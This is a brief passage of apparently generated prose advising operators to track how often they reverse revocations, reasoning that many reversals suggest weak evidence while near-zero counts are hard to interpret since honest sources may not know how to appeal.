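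Operators should also track how many revocations they later reverse. If they reverse many, reviewers are probably acting on weak evidence. A number near zero is harder to interpret, because honest sources may not know how to appeal.
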